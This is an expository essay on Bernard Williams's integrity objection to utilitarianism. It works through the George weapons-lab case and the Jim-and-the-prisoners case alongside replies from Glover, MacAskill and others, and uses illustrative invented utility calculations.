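# Williams's integrity objection to utilitarianism and the cases of Jim and George

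## Utilitarianism, responsibility and integrity: what the cases presuppose

The integrity objection is an argument against utilitarianism by the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). Utilitarianism is the view that people should choose the option that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Williams argued that people who really thought this way would have to treat their own deepest commitments as one set of satisfactions among everybody's, and would become alienated from their own actions. He built the argument on two invented cases. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in weapons research, which he opposes. Jim, a traveller, is invited to kill one prisoner so that nineteen others will go free.

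Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, attributes much of utilitarianism's current unpopularity among moral philosophers to the objection. He also finds the objection hard to make precise, and the literature contains many readings of it. Much of the disagreement comes from a few words that Williams used in his own way.

The argument first appeared in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), a short book containing one essay for the theory and one against. J. J. C. Smart wrote the first, defending act-utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an action depends only on its effects on the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps all sentient beings. Rule-utilitarians look instead at the consequences of everyone's following a rule. Smart thought this was a kind of rule worship, because if the aim is happiness, there is no reason to keep a rule when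 breaking it does more good. He did not try to prove his view. He thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he appealed to an attitude he expected his readers to share, a general benevolence towards mankind. He thought that anyone who keeps to a moral rule when this leads to avoidable misery is open to a charge of heartlessness.

Williams wrote his essay after reading Smart's, though not as a point-by-point reply. He liked that Smart made so few apologies, and he agreed that utilitarianism, consistently carried through, is a distinctive way of looking at human action. Some of what Smart found agreeable in it struck Williams as horrible, but he did not want his case to depend on readers feeling the same horror. He thought they should first ask whether they accept the utilitarian's way of looking at a question, and only then whether they agree with the answer. The cases of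 George and Jim are meant to help with the first question, so a reader who treats them as simple counterexamples misunderstands the argument.

### What makes a view consequentialist

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of the states of affairs it leads to, whatever one thinks makes them valuable. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that says happiness makes them valuable. Like economists, Williams mostly used "happiness" to mean people getting what they want or prefer, not a pleasant sensation. He blamed some of utilitarianism's faults on its account of happiness and others on its consequentialist structure. He therefore needed to say exactly what that structure is, which proved difficult.

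Something must be valuable in itself, because if everything owed its value to its consequences, the explanation of why anything is valuable would never end. Consequentialists hold that only states of affairs are valuable in themselves. But almost anything can be redescribed as a state of affairs. A Kantian who cares about people acting from duty could say that he values the state of affairs in which people act from duty, and that rewording alone would make him a consequentialist. Ruling that actions never have value in themselves would prevent this, but it would exclude too much. People do things for their own sake, and a sensible utilitarian will want to count an enjoyable walk itself, not just a pleasant feeling that follows it.

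Williams avoided this difficulty by looking at what follows from calling an act right. For a consequentialist, if I did the right thing, then the state of affairs I brought about (which may include my doing the act) was better than any other I could have brought about. For a non-consequentialist, that does not follow. Suppose I have made a promise, and keeping it will somehow tempt several other people to break theirs. I can think that a world with more kept promises is better and still think that the right thing for me to do is to keep mine, because other people's promises are not my business, or not in the same way as my own. I would then be judging an act right even though I believe it leaves the world worse than it might have been.

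To reject consequentialism, therefore, one need only think that some kind of act is sometimes right even though another available act would have led to something better. Williams insisted that one need not think any kind of act is wrong whatever the consequences. He called it a mark of sense to believe that none is, because for any action specified in advance one can imagine a situation so awful that one ought to do something else. He did not see how anyone could have much faith in a list of exceptionless prohibitions without supposing that it had supernatural backing.

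Williams thought people confuse the two ideas partly because of language. "Nothing is absolutely wrong" can mean that every prohibition has exceptions or that everything depends on the consequences. He also described a gradual slide. Someone admits that an extreme enough case would justify an exception, begins comparing extreme cases with one another, and, once used to that, can find no good reason to think differently about ordinary ones. Williams had some sympathy for the person who refuses to start making such comparisons because he finds certain situations so monstrous that it seems insane to work out what one would do in them. But the integrity objection does not depend on this refusal, and a critic who replies that even George would have to give way if the stakes were high enough has not yet contradicted Williams.

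### Negative responsibility

The feature of consequentialism that matters most for the two cases is the doctrine that one is as responsible for what one allows or fails to prevent as for what one brings about. Williams called it negative responsibility. He thought it follows directly from placing all ultimate value in states of affairs:

1. Only states of affairs have value in themselves, and I ought to bring about the best one within my reach.
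2. What bears on my decision, then, is what the world will contain if I do a certain act X and what it will contain if I do not.
3. Once I have described each outcome fully, it makes no further difference how it comes about. A causal route that runs through somebody else's decision is still a causal route.
4. Suppose I know that if I do X, outcome O1 will follow, that if I refrain, outcome O2 will follow, and that O2 is worse than O1.
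5. If I then refrain voluntarily, I am responsible for O2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) gives the example of a gunman looking for someone whose whereabouts I know. For the utilitarian, it cannot matter in itself whether the person dies because I pull the trigger or because I refuse to lie to the gunman. It may matter indirectly, through my later conduct or other people's fears, but the utilitarian counts these effects as part of the outcomes.

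"Responsible" has a fairly thin sense here. It means that when I decide, I have to answer for O2 just as I would for anything I did with my own hands. Whether anyone ought to blame me afterwards is a separate question. Smart treated praise and blame as further acts, to be judged by their own effects, so a utilitarian might think that I did wrong but that it is better not to blame me.

The derivation depends mostly on step 3, which a consequentialist might hope to resist. If actions can be part of a state of affairs, she can say that a killing is worse than an accidental death, and so that my killing someone makes the world worse in a way that a mere death would not. But other people's killings make the world worse in the same way, so if my one killing would prevent several of theirs, the sum still comes out in favour of my doing it. To get a different result, she would have to give extra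 weight to the killing's being *mine*. She would then be treating who acts as a consideration in its own right, which the derivation leaves out.

Williams connected this to a much more widely shared idea. Many people think morality requires impartiality, at least in the sense that "it's me" is never by itself a moral reason for a benefit to go to one person rather than another. If two people need the same medicine, my being one of them does not strengthen my claim. This principle concerns who receives benefits and harms. Williams argued that the consequentialist extends it to who *produces* them, so that it makes no moral difference in itself whether an outcome comes about through me or through someone else. He called this the extreme of impartiality. It disregards the agent's identity altogether and leaves only what he called a "locus of causal intervention", a point at which the course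 of events can be changed.

Williams thought this extension of impartiality helped to explain utilitarianism's appeal. A person who declines to treat himself as special, even in relation to his own acts, can look more morally serious than one who worries about his own part in things. Williams mistrusted that high-mindedness. The extension also needs a further argument. The first kind of impartiality stops me from taking more than my share, and I can accept it fully without believing that other people's wrongdoing is as much my concern as my own. In the derivation above, the only argument for that second claim is consequentialism itself.

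Williams attacked negative responsibility by distinguishing my projects from someone else's, rather than by using two familiar objections. One is that acting differs from letting things happen. He thought this difference important, but too unclear to rely on in very hard cases. The other is that the duty to improve the world would have no limit. He thought this a real problem, but not one that affected cases like Jim's, where nobody would think it adequate for Jim to say that the prisoners were none of his business.

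### Projects, commitments and ground projects

Williams never defined "project", and his examples range widely. They include desires for the necessities of life, for oneself or one's family and friends, as well as objects of taste and intellectual, cultural and creative pursuits. They also include causes, such as Zionism and the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, and projects that flow from a more general disposition, such as a hatred of injustice, cruelty or killing. A project in this sense is anything a person aims at or cares about that can guide action. Venkatesh sensibly excludes habits, which move us without our noticing, and addictions, which move us without our approval.

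The utilitarian project of bringing about the best outcomes cannot be the only project people have. If the best outcome consists largely of people succeeding in what they want to do, they must want to do something other than bring about the best outcome, or the utilitarian has nothing to promote. In his half of the 1973 book, Williams treats this as a problem for one simple kind of utilitarian, who counts only self-regarding wants and leaves out projects, such as a hatred of injustice, that already refer to other people's interests. This utilitarian sees only selfish appetites and impersonal benevolence in human beings, and misses everything in between, which includes most of what people care about.

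"Commitment" is Williams's 1973 word for a project with which a person is deeply identified. A person may be committed to another human being or a political cause, but Williams also allowed for careers and institutions, and even for the pursuit of danger or a belief in one's own genius. A strong desire is not necessarily a commitment. Venkatesh points out that a starving person's desire to eat may be overwhelming without defining who they are. His example of someone with a commitment is the opera-lover who has learned the history of the form, follows the new productions and will argue for its value, unlike someone who just likes the tune of an aria. Williams allowed that a commitment might be what a person's life is about only for a time.

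Marshall (2025), in the master's thesis *The Meaning of Integrity*, reads commitments more narrowly, as a person's judgements about right and wrong rather than desires for oneself. This fits George, whose opposition to chemical weapons is plainly a moral conviction. But Williams's list of commitments also includes the pursuit of danger and one's own genius, which are hard to understand as judgements about right and wrong, so the wider reading is probably right.

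Williams introduced the term "ground project" later, in "Persons, Character and Morality", which the Philosophie.ch bibliography lists under 1976. According to Adrian Piper's summary in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives him a reason for living, supplies the drive that carries him into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. It can be altruistic, centre on one other person, or even call for self-sacrifice. Thomas sums up the central idea in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024) by saying that ground projects answer the question of why one goes on at all.

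The two terms overlap but differ slightly in meaning. Someone might be thoroughly committed to saving a local hospital for five years and never think of it as a reason to be alive. Commentators often use the later term to explain the earlier argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry does. This does little harm if readers remember that the 1973 argument requires George to take his opposition to chemical weapons seriously, but doesn't require his will to live to depend on it.

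### Integrity

Williams used "integrity" to mean the unity of a person with the projects and convictions from which their actions flow. This is closer than the everyday sense to the word's Latin root, which suggests a thing left whole or untouched. In everyday English, a person of integrity is honest or sticks to principles under pressure, like Venkatesh's example of a judge who will run a fair trial however large the bribe. A scrupulously honest civil servant might lack integrity in Williams's sense, if nothing she did all day came from anything she cared about. Someone who has it may not be good, because the projects and convictions that are most deeply their own may be bad.

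Integrity is especially easy to confuse with clean hands, the wish to keep oneself free of wrongdoing whatever happens to other people. If Williams were defending that, his critics would have a good reply. Jonathan Glover had described people who refuse distasteful acts as having a possessive attitude towards their own virtue, and Williams took up the charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976). He granted that people can have the fault of caring about their own generosity or loyalty when they should care about the person who needs help. A man has this fault if he defies the general good for the sake of his image of himself as a great Tristan, but not if he does so out of love for Isolde. But utilitarians can have it too. Williams imagined one who abandons somebody who depends on him, in the name of the general welfare, and who mostly cares about being the sort of person who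 serves the general welfare.

He then argued that integrity is not a motive, and hence not a self-regarding one. Generous people think about what somebody needs, not about their own generosity. Likewise, people who act with integrity are moved by thoughts of the cause, the person or the work, not of their own integrity. Even someone who says "not through me" has not told us his motive, which might be a fear of pollution, or pride, or that he cannot stand what he is being asked to do. For this reason Williams doubted that integrity was a virtue like generosity or even courage, though he did think it admirable. Marshall goes further and makes it a property of practically every functioning agent, which makes it hard to see why it would be admirable. Nor can integrity be taught directly, since one can only bring a child up to care about something and to have what it takes to live accordingly.

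A utilitarian could accept all of this and reply that if integrity gets in the way of the general good, perhaps we should forget about integrity. Williams anticipated this reply and argued that the utilitarian is in no position to make it. On her own account, the general good consists largely of people pursuing things they care about. Williams thought that her theory cuts people off from both their pursuits and their actions. If she cannot explain how a person's actions come out of those pursuits, she does not understand happiness either.

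## George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is finding it extremely hard to get a job. His poor health limits the work he can do. His wife works to support the family, but they have small children and serious trouble arranging childcare, and the strain is harming all of them, especially the children. An older chemist who knows about their situation tells George he can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes that kind of warfare.

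The older man replies that he is not too keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal. He admits in confidence that he is offering George the job partly because this other man alarms him. George is deeply attached to his wife, who sees nothing particularly wrong with such research. Williams asks what George should do.

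Williams chose details that rule out easy reasons for George to refuse. George's wife would not mind his accepting, so he cannot refuse for her sake, and he cannot tell himself that there will be fewer weapons if he stays away. In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams conceded that examples like this one arbitrarily restrict what the agent can do, and he told readers who minded to rework it in a richer form. George says he "cannot" accept before he hears about the rival, and Williams never tells us how he answers afterwards.

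### Adding up the consequences

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought that a utilitarian would also find this answer obvious, while many other people would wonder whether it could possibly be right. Some invented numbers, which are not from Williams, help to show why it looks obvious to a utilitarian. Suppose the research will do 10 units of harm if the rival gets the post and 6 if George does, the salary will bring George's family 2 units of benefit, and the work will cause George 1 unit of distress.

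- Accepting: −6 + 2 − 1 = −5
- Refusing: −10

On this utilitarian calculation, George should accept the job by a margin of 5. Refusing would be better only if his distress exceeded 6, so the result is the same whether or not a utilitarian may count that distress. Williams raised that question with his example of a resented minority.

Utilitarians who dislike this answer often look for further consequences. Taking the job might change George for the worse, influence people who hear about it, or bar him from more useful work later on. Williams was suspicious of such appeals because he thought people accept them on much weaker evidence when they support the conventional answer. For example, someone might suppose that telling one lie will make people in general less truthful. He also doubted that George would set a precedent, because George holds no public position and most people have probably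 made up their minds about weapons research.

George's wife is more of a problem for the utilitarian. Williams thought that she has some reason to care about George's integrity and his own sense of it, whereas the prisoners in Jim's case rightly have no interest in Jim's. He doubted that a utilitarian could describe this difference. A utilitarian can count it as a harm to her if George comes home miserable. But she might also mind that he no longer lives by his beliefs, and still mind after he has cheered up.

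Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case. He said this is not hard to see once one views George's decision as coming from George's own convictions, though he was much less sure about Jim. He offered no separate proof, so his verdict alone is unlikely to persuade a utilitarian who does not share it. But the older chemist's argument may be a bad one by utilitarian standards, in which case the two sides would agree about George.

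### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examined that argument two years after Williams's essay came out. Glover, who mostly sides with the consequentialist, starts from a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. The same reasoning could excuse much else, since there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer, to supervise a gas chamber at Belsen or to be chief torturer for the South African police. Hardly anyone takes the excuse seriously in those cases, but anyone who thinks that moral decisions should depend on the difference they make will find it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

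Glover separates the argument that someone else will do the job anyway from a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each taking one villager's lunch. The following week the bandits have moral qualms, so each of them takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit thinks he has harmed no one, although the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concludes that we should charge each bandit with a hundredth of the total harm. This would be a good answer to a chemist who said that his experiments were a tiny part of a huge weapons programme. It doesn't answer George's older friend, whose argument is like saying that another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out.

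Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help either. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that utilitarians must describe "the same" in full. They should ask what would happen if every qualified biologist with such an offer accepted it in cases where someone equally qualified would otherwise do so. There would then be just as much research as before. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can give a different answer, but then the test can recommend disasters. A country that disarms because everyone ought to disarm may be the only one to do so, and its neighbours may destroy it.

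It is still odd that, by this reasoning, no chemist in a laboratory has done wrong if each can truthfully say that someone else would have taken the job, even though the weapons get made. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a doctoral thesis in defence of utilitarianism, treats this sort of difficulty as a separate objection that he also finds in Williams. He calls it the problem of pre-emption, and thinks it exposes a tension between two utilitarian aims, making a difference and achieving the best outcomes. His answer is a "collectivist" utilitarianism, which looks at what people do as groups. That may well be the right approach when all the chemists are reluctant, but it helps George less, because his rival is not reluctant and will not join him in refusing.

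Glover thought side effects offered a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down a weapons job on principle can look for more useful work, while the other applicants are probably not choosing their work for its usefulness. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses and explains why, he does a little to discredit it, whereas a rival who failed to get the job would only complain about the job market. Refusing also leaves him free to campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

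Glover also considered the effects on the scientist himself. Suppose he plans to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed, which is close to what the older chemist hopes George will do. Glover thought that a man who lives a lie at work will find it hard not to lie in the rest of his life. He may also feel disgusted with himself however often he goes over his reasons, much as an atheist with a strict religious childhood may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. Glover took this disgust seriously on consequentialist grounds, because people who have lost their self-respect tend to stop behaving well.

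Some effects also reinforce themselves. Glover calls these spirals, and his main example is a small political party that loses votes, looks unable to win, and so loses more votes. One can imagine the same with weapons research. If enough chemists refused it, the work might become disreputable, and the next chemist would find it easier to refuse.

But Glover admitted that one can always strengthen the example until these considerations no longer apply. The scientist could be obscure, so that unlike Bertrand Russell he influences hardly anyone by his choice. He could have a large family in difficulties and almost no chance of any other job, let alone a useful scientific one. This is very close to George's case, and here Glover thought one should accept the argument. He preferred that to absolute prohibitions, or to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that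 the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected to the principle because other people will probably suffer so that one can keep one's hands clean. He added that people who accept the argument should sometimes not publish the fact, and joked about hiding this point at the end of his essay.

For a consequentialist, then, replaceability excuses George only if someone else really will take the job and will do enough harm in it, and only if George has nothing sufficiently better to do with his time or his refusal. Varying the invented example shows how much turns on this:

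| Change to the invented example | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −10 |
| George would be as zealous as the rival | −9 | −10 |
| George would be as zealous, and his family does not need the money | −11 | −10 |
| Nobody else would take the job | −5 | 0 |
| George could find other work worth 6 in all | −5 | −4 |

### Replaceability and the choice of a career

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turns the argument into advice for graduates. He starts with good jobs. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the next-best applicant would save nine, she saves only one more life a week by taking the post. MacAskill thinks she would typically do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would give away very little. The same subtraction applies to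 harmful jobs. If George would do 6 units of harm and his replacement would do 10, George prevents 4 units of harm by taking the job.

MacAskill thinks that non-consequentialists should often accept this too, since they usually object to harmful careers on behalf of the victims. Suppose an engineer at a petrochemical company gives away much of her salary and causes no more carbon emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and some people better off, and the victims of climate change would ask her to take it if they understood the situation.

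The question is harder when taking the job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat may harm different poor people than her replacement would have. MacAskill still thinks the job can be the better choice if she foresees the harm but does not intend it, and either does less harm than her replacement would have or does far more good with her earnings. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not extend the argument to careers such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp, but he classes the arms industry as merely controversial.

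George might pass these tests. The weapons he helps to develop may kill different people from those the rival would have helped to kill, so he cannot claim that nobody will be worse off. But he intends no deaths, and fewer people would probably die if he took the job. Schindler's case is still much easier, because his factories saved 1,200 lives, while George could point only to his salary and to slower weapons research.

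Both men also seem to know a good deal about what would happen without them. The older chemist says that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to a rival who is likely to be more zealous. People choosing a career seldom know even that much. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, partly withdrew its earlier emphasis on replaceability. It suggested asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and pointed out that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. In George's case, suppose that if he refuses, the rival gets the post with probability p and otherwise nobody does. Refusing then scores −10p, and accepting is better only if p is above one half.

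MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George's convictions, but replies that most graduates are not like George. Many have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and some are still deciding what to be committed to. Others are mistaken about what their commitment requires. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because such companies damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her pay, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to change her mind about the job. He cites Friedrich Engels, who did work he hated in a capitalist firm to pay for Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels acted with greater integrity than if he had decided he could not bring himself to do it.

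One could press this point against George himself, though MacAskill does not. If George only wants there to be fewer chemical weapons, the older chemist is offering him a way to pursue his own commitment, and he has no disagreement with the utilitarian. For the case to work as Williams wants, George must also be unwilling to make the weapons himself. Pacifists who refuse to fight are similar, since their refusal doesn't usually depend on how well their replacements would fight. This unwillingness also makes George unlike Engels, who worked in a business he disliked and sent the proceeds to the cause, because George would be doing the very thing he opposes and could help his cause only by doing it badly.

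### What George means by "cannot"

George tells the older chemist that he *cannot* accept, although nothing stops him from signing the contract. Williams returned to this sense of "cannot" in his 1992 paper *Moral Incapacity*. A moral incapacity is an inability, because of one's character, to do a certain thing knowingly. We usually mention it as praise, as when we say that a friend would not be capable of betraying someone. The word "knowingly" matters because if George spent a year on a compound without learning of its military purpose, this would not show that he had been capable of weapons research all along.

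Williams considered the pessimistic view that nobody really has such incapacities, because everyone would do anything under enough pressure. He agreed that ingenious coercion or brutal circumstances can almost always get a person to do what they thought they couldn't. George would presumably take the job if someone held a gun to his wife's head. But Williams thought that a moral incapacity need not withstand that kind of pressure. It must be "proof against rewards". If the laboratory doubled the salary and George then found that he could accept, he would have been wrong to think he couldn't.

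This test does not quite settle George's case. The salary is a reward, although most of the benefit would go to his children. The rival's zeal is neither a reward nor a threat, and George might refuse any amount of money but still give way when he thought about what the other man would do. Even a real incapacity would not show that refusing is right. Glover says that if the man who refuses to shoot in Williams's other example just could not bring himself to do it, he has an admirable trait with too strong a grip on him. A utilitarian could say the same about George, admiring him but wishing he had taken the job.

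Williams needs a further claim about what counts as a reason for someone with a commitment. In the 1973 essay he had described people who find certain courses of action unthinkable. These actions mostly do not occur to them, and they would consider it dishonourable or absurd even to treat them as options. On this view, a commitment makes some opposing considerations irrelevant rather than merely outweighing them. In T. M. Scanlon's example, my rich uncle is flourishing at seventy-three and I badly need money for my life's project. This gives me no reason to hope for his heart attack, not even a weak reason that my moral principles outweigh.

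This argument is persuasive about the money. Someone who seriously considered what salary would compensate him for making nerve gas would not be strongly opposed to it. The argument is less persuasive about the rest of the older chemist's case. George's children are suffering, and a father who said that this was not even a reason to take the job would seem to have something wrong with him. The extra deaths that the rival might cause also look like a reason, especially to someone who opposes these weapons because of what they do to people. So even if commitments make some considerations irrelevant, the most important reasons for taking the job probably remain relevant, and George still has to decide how to respond to them.

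### The cost of losing a commitment

Venkatesh thinks a utilitarian can accept most of this. If no salary could bring George to take the job, then taking it for a salary is impossible for him. Utilitarians do not ask people to do the impossible, so they need not count the salary as a reason for him to take it. If he can take the job, he can do so only by dropping his commitment, and the older chemist has left out the loss that would involve.

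Venkatesh thinks a great deal would probably be lost if George took the job. Part of the loss would be George's own. People need a secure sense of who they are, and it hurts to have that called into question, as it hurts adults to discover that they were adopted. The loss to everyone else may be larger. George's opposition to chemical weapons would otherwise affect how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says whenever the subject comes up, perhaps for several decades. Each of these acts may do only a little good, but there are many of them, and George would be giving them all up for the single act of taking the job. A utilitarian should therefore recommend the job only if it does more good than everything it displaces.

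Suppose this loss comes to 9. Accepting then scores −5 − 9 = −14, against −10 for refusing, so the utilitarian tells George to turn the job down. Any loss above 5 would have the same effect. This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks utilitarians *must* send George to the laboratory, and Venkatesh's George will refuse in a fairly wide range of circumstances.

But refusing is ahead by only 4, so if the salary were worth more than 6 to his family, George should accept, and his opposition would no longer withstand any reward. He should also accept if the rival were so zealous as to do 20 units of harm. Worse, the answer depends on how effective an opponent he is. Imagine a second George who has the same convictions but is too shy to argue with anyone, lives where his vote makes no difference and gets ill on marches. Losing his commitment might do 2 units of harm, and he should take the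 job. Williams's objection applies equally to him, since he would be acting just as much against what he believes.

Venkatesh thinks that how firmly someone holds to a commitment should depend on how valuable it is, and Williams also allowed that George would give way in an extreme enough situation. Both therefore think there is a point at which George takes the job, but they disagree about what he is protecting until then. For the utilitarian, George's opposition to chemical weapons is worth preserving because it is useful. But George opposes the weapons because they choke people to death, and it would be strange if he refused the job mainly to preserve his own opposition. So I think the utilitarian reply gives Williams's answer for a reason that Williams would not accept.

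It is also doubtful whether the case allows a loss of 9 for George's convictions. George could take the job and stay opposed, and Venkatesh accepts that a person can act against a commitment once without ceasing to hold it. The older chemist is counting on George to stay opposed, which is why he expects 6 units of harm instead of 10. If George keeps his convictions, much of the loss of 9 disappears and accepting scores something like −5. If he loses them, he may become as zealous as the rival, and his distress will go too. Accepting then scores −10 + 2 − 9 = −17. A utilitarian cannot use the 6 from the first outcome and the 9 from the second in the same sum.

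Venkatesh answers that George could stay opposed to chemical weapons but probably won't. At the laboratory he would hear more arguments for them, have to give up campaigning against them, and depend on them for his income. MacAskill, who worries about idealists being corrupted by their colleagues, suggests that they announce their intentions publicly so that backing out would be embarrassing. George can hardly do this, because his employers would learn that he had come to slow them down. With the invented numbers, he should refuse the job if the chance of his changing sides is above five in twelve. If he would lose 4 units' worth of useful campaigning even while he stayed opposed, the threshold falls to one in eight.

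## Jim and the twenty prisoners

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes by accident into the central square of a small town. Twenty people are tied up against a wall, most of them terrified and a few defiant, with several armed men in uniform in front of them. Williams calls the twenty "Indians"; this report calls them prisoners. After questioning Jim, the captain explains that there have been protests against the government. The prisoners are a random group of local people, and his men are about to kill them to deter others from protesting.

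But Jim is an honoured visitor from another land, so the captain offers him a guest's privilege of killing one prisoner. If Jim accepts, the captain will let the other nineteen go to mark the occasion. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived. Jim desperately recalls schoolboy adventure stories and wonders whether he could get hold of a gun and threaten the soldiers, but this would clearly fail, and they would kill him along with the prisoners. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the situation and are begging him to accept. Williams asks what Jim should do.

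As in George's case, most of these details rule out an easy solution. Jim cannot stage a rescue, and he cannot refuse for the prisoners' sake because they want him to accept. He also has no history with the captain. In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams conceded that such examples have a weakness, which is that they leave out how the agent got into the situation and any moral considerations that might follow from it. If Jim had been selling rifles to the captain, for example, he would bear more responsibility than he does as a botanist who arrived by accident.

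A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot, since one death is better than twenty. This holds even if the captain is unlikely to keep his word. Suppose he keeps it with probability q and otherwise has the remaining prisoners killed. If Jim shoots, the expected number of deaths is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 20, or 20 − 19q. If Jim refuses, it is 20. Unless there are further effects to count, shooting is better for any q above zero, because the man Jim shoots would have died anyway.

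Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though people who know the case only by reputation often assume he wanted Jim to refuse. He doubted that the utilitarian's answer is *obviously* right, and he denied that one could find it by asking only the utilitarian's questions. Even if the utilitarian gets the right answer quickly, Williams thought, she leaves out something that matters to many people when they think about such cases, namely that a person has a special responsibility for his own actions that he does not have for anyone else's.

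### Pedro's killing as an outcome of Jim's refusal

If Jim refuses, twenty people die, but Williams thought this description leaves out that *Pedro kills them*. Pedro brings about the deaths, but his killing the prisoners is simply what he does, not something he brings about. The killing can, however, be an outcome of what Jim does. In general, Williams said, the outcome of my action can include somebody else's action but not my action itself.

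Pedro's killing the prisoners counts as an outcome of Jim's refusal simply because Pedro would not have done it if Jim had accepted. This is a weak test, since it also makes the killing an outcome of Pedro's parents having met. Williams allowed that the link might be enough for us to speak of Jim's responsibility in some sense, and the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the killing. But the link is not enough for us to say that Jim *made* it happen. He could have done that only by making Pedro shoot, and his refusal does not make Pedro shoot. If the captain answered that Jim had left him with no alternative, he would be lying. It would be different if Jim had threatened to have Pedro's children killed unless Pedro fired.

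Williams therefore thought it misleading to picture Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, as if Pedro were a tool. Pedro has his own intentions and projects, and Jim's refusal leaves him an opportunity to carry them out. (The plan is actually the captain's, though Williams mostly talks about Pedro.) Williams suggested looking instead at how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision. An hour earlier, Jim had no reason to shoot anybody. He has one now because of what some armed men have decided to do, and on the utilitarian view his duty would be different if they wanted something else. Williams wrote that a utilitarian agent in this case is "our man in South America", someone who happens to be in a position to affect the outcome.

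The fact that the captain's projects determine Jim's decision does not alone count for much against utilitarianism. Other people's bad behaviour often gives us duties. When a drunk driver hits a child, what the ambulance crew ought to do next depends heavily on what the driver did, and nobody thinks this gives the crew a grievance against morality. If the captain had offered to spare all twenty prisoners in return for a song, his projects would have determined Jim's decision just as thoroughly, and Jim should obviously have sung. Jim's actual position is unusual because the captain's plan gives him a reason to do something he would normally regard as among the worst things a person can do.

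Suppose Jim could also take the gun and kill all twenty prisoners himself. Williams did not discuss this option, but it helps to isolate what he thought utilitarianism was missing.

| What Jim does | Deaths | Who kills | Does Jim make the deaths happen? | Utilitarian ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts and shoots one prisoner | 1 | Jim | Yes | Best |
| Refuses | 20 | Pedro | No | Joint worst |
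| Shoots all twenty prisoners | 20 | Jim | Yes | Joint worst |

If Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty prisoners, so a utilitarian has no reason in principle to prefer Jim's refusing to his shooting all twenty himself. If Pedro had a sore shoulder and Jim did not mind shooting them, utilitarianism would even slightly favour Jim's doing it. Hardly anyone would think about the choice like this. Jim may have made a terrible mistake if he could not bring himself to shoot one prisoner, but shooting all twenty in Pedro's place would make him a murderer.

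The utilitarian can explain some of this. Someone who would volunteer to shoot twenty strangers is likely to do more harm later, so we have good reason to fear him, to blame him more severely and to discourage others from becoming like him. But these reasons concern Jim's character and what he may do next. If he will fall ill and die that evening, and nobody will ever hear what he did, they no longer affect the utilitarian's calculation, and the two options again count as equally good.

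She might also use the difference between the options to break ties. Jim should then prefer that Pedro kill twenty people rather than kill twenty himself, but he should still shoot one to save nineteen. This would give Williams's answers in all three cases. However, a tie-breaker makes no difference when the numbers are unequal. If one prisoner could escape only if Jim did the shooting, Jim would have to shoot the other nineteen, and he would have to find that choice as easy as any other choice between nineteen deaths and twenty.

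### Acting and refraining

Williams thought the distinction between acting and refraining from acting was too unclear to rely on in a case as difficult as Jim's, though he found it hard to think of a moral outlook that could do without it altogether. Using this distinction, one could naturally explain the table by saying that Jim acts when he shoots and merely refrains from acting when he refuses, and many opponents of utilitarianism have said something like this.

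Changing the captain's offer shows the difficulty. Suppose first that he takes silence as a refusal, so Jim can refuse by standing still. Now suppose instead that he takes silence as acceptance, so Jim must shout "No" to refuse, and that if Jim accepts, Pedro will shoot one prisoner and free the rest. In this second version, all twenty die if Jim acts, and only one dies if he does nothing. Yet it would be odd if refusing by shouting "No" made him a killer of twenty people when refusing by standing still would not.

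Williams preferred to distinguish between *my projects* and *someone else's*. This often gives the same result, since people usually act to advance their own projects, but not always. A different Jim might stand to inherit land from one of the prisoners and refuse the offer so that Pedro will kill that prisoner. This Jim would only be saying no, as the original Jim might, but the death would serve his own project, and we would judge him very differently.

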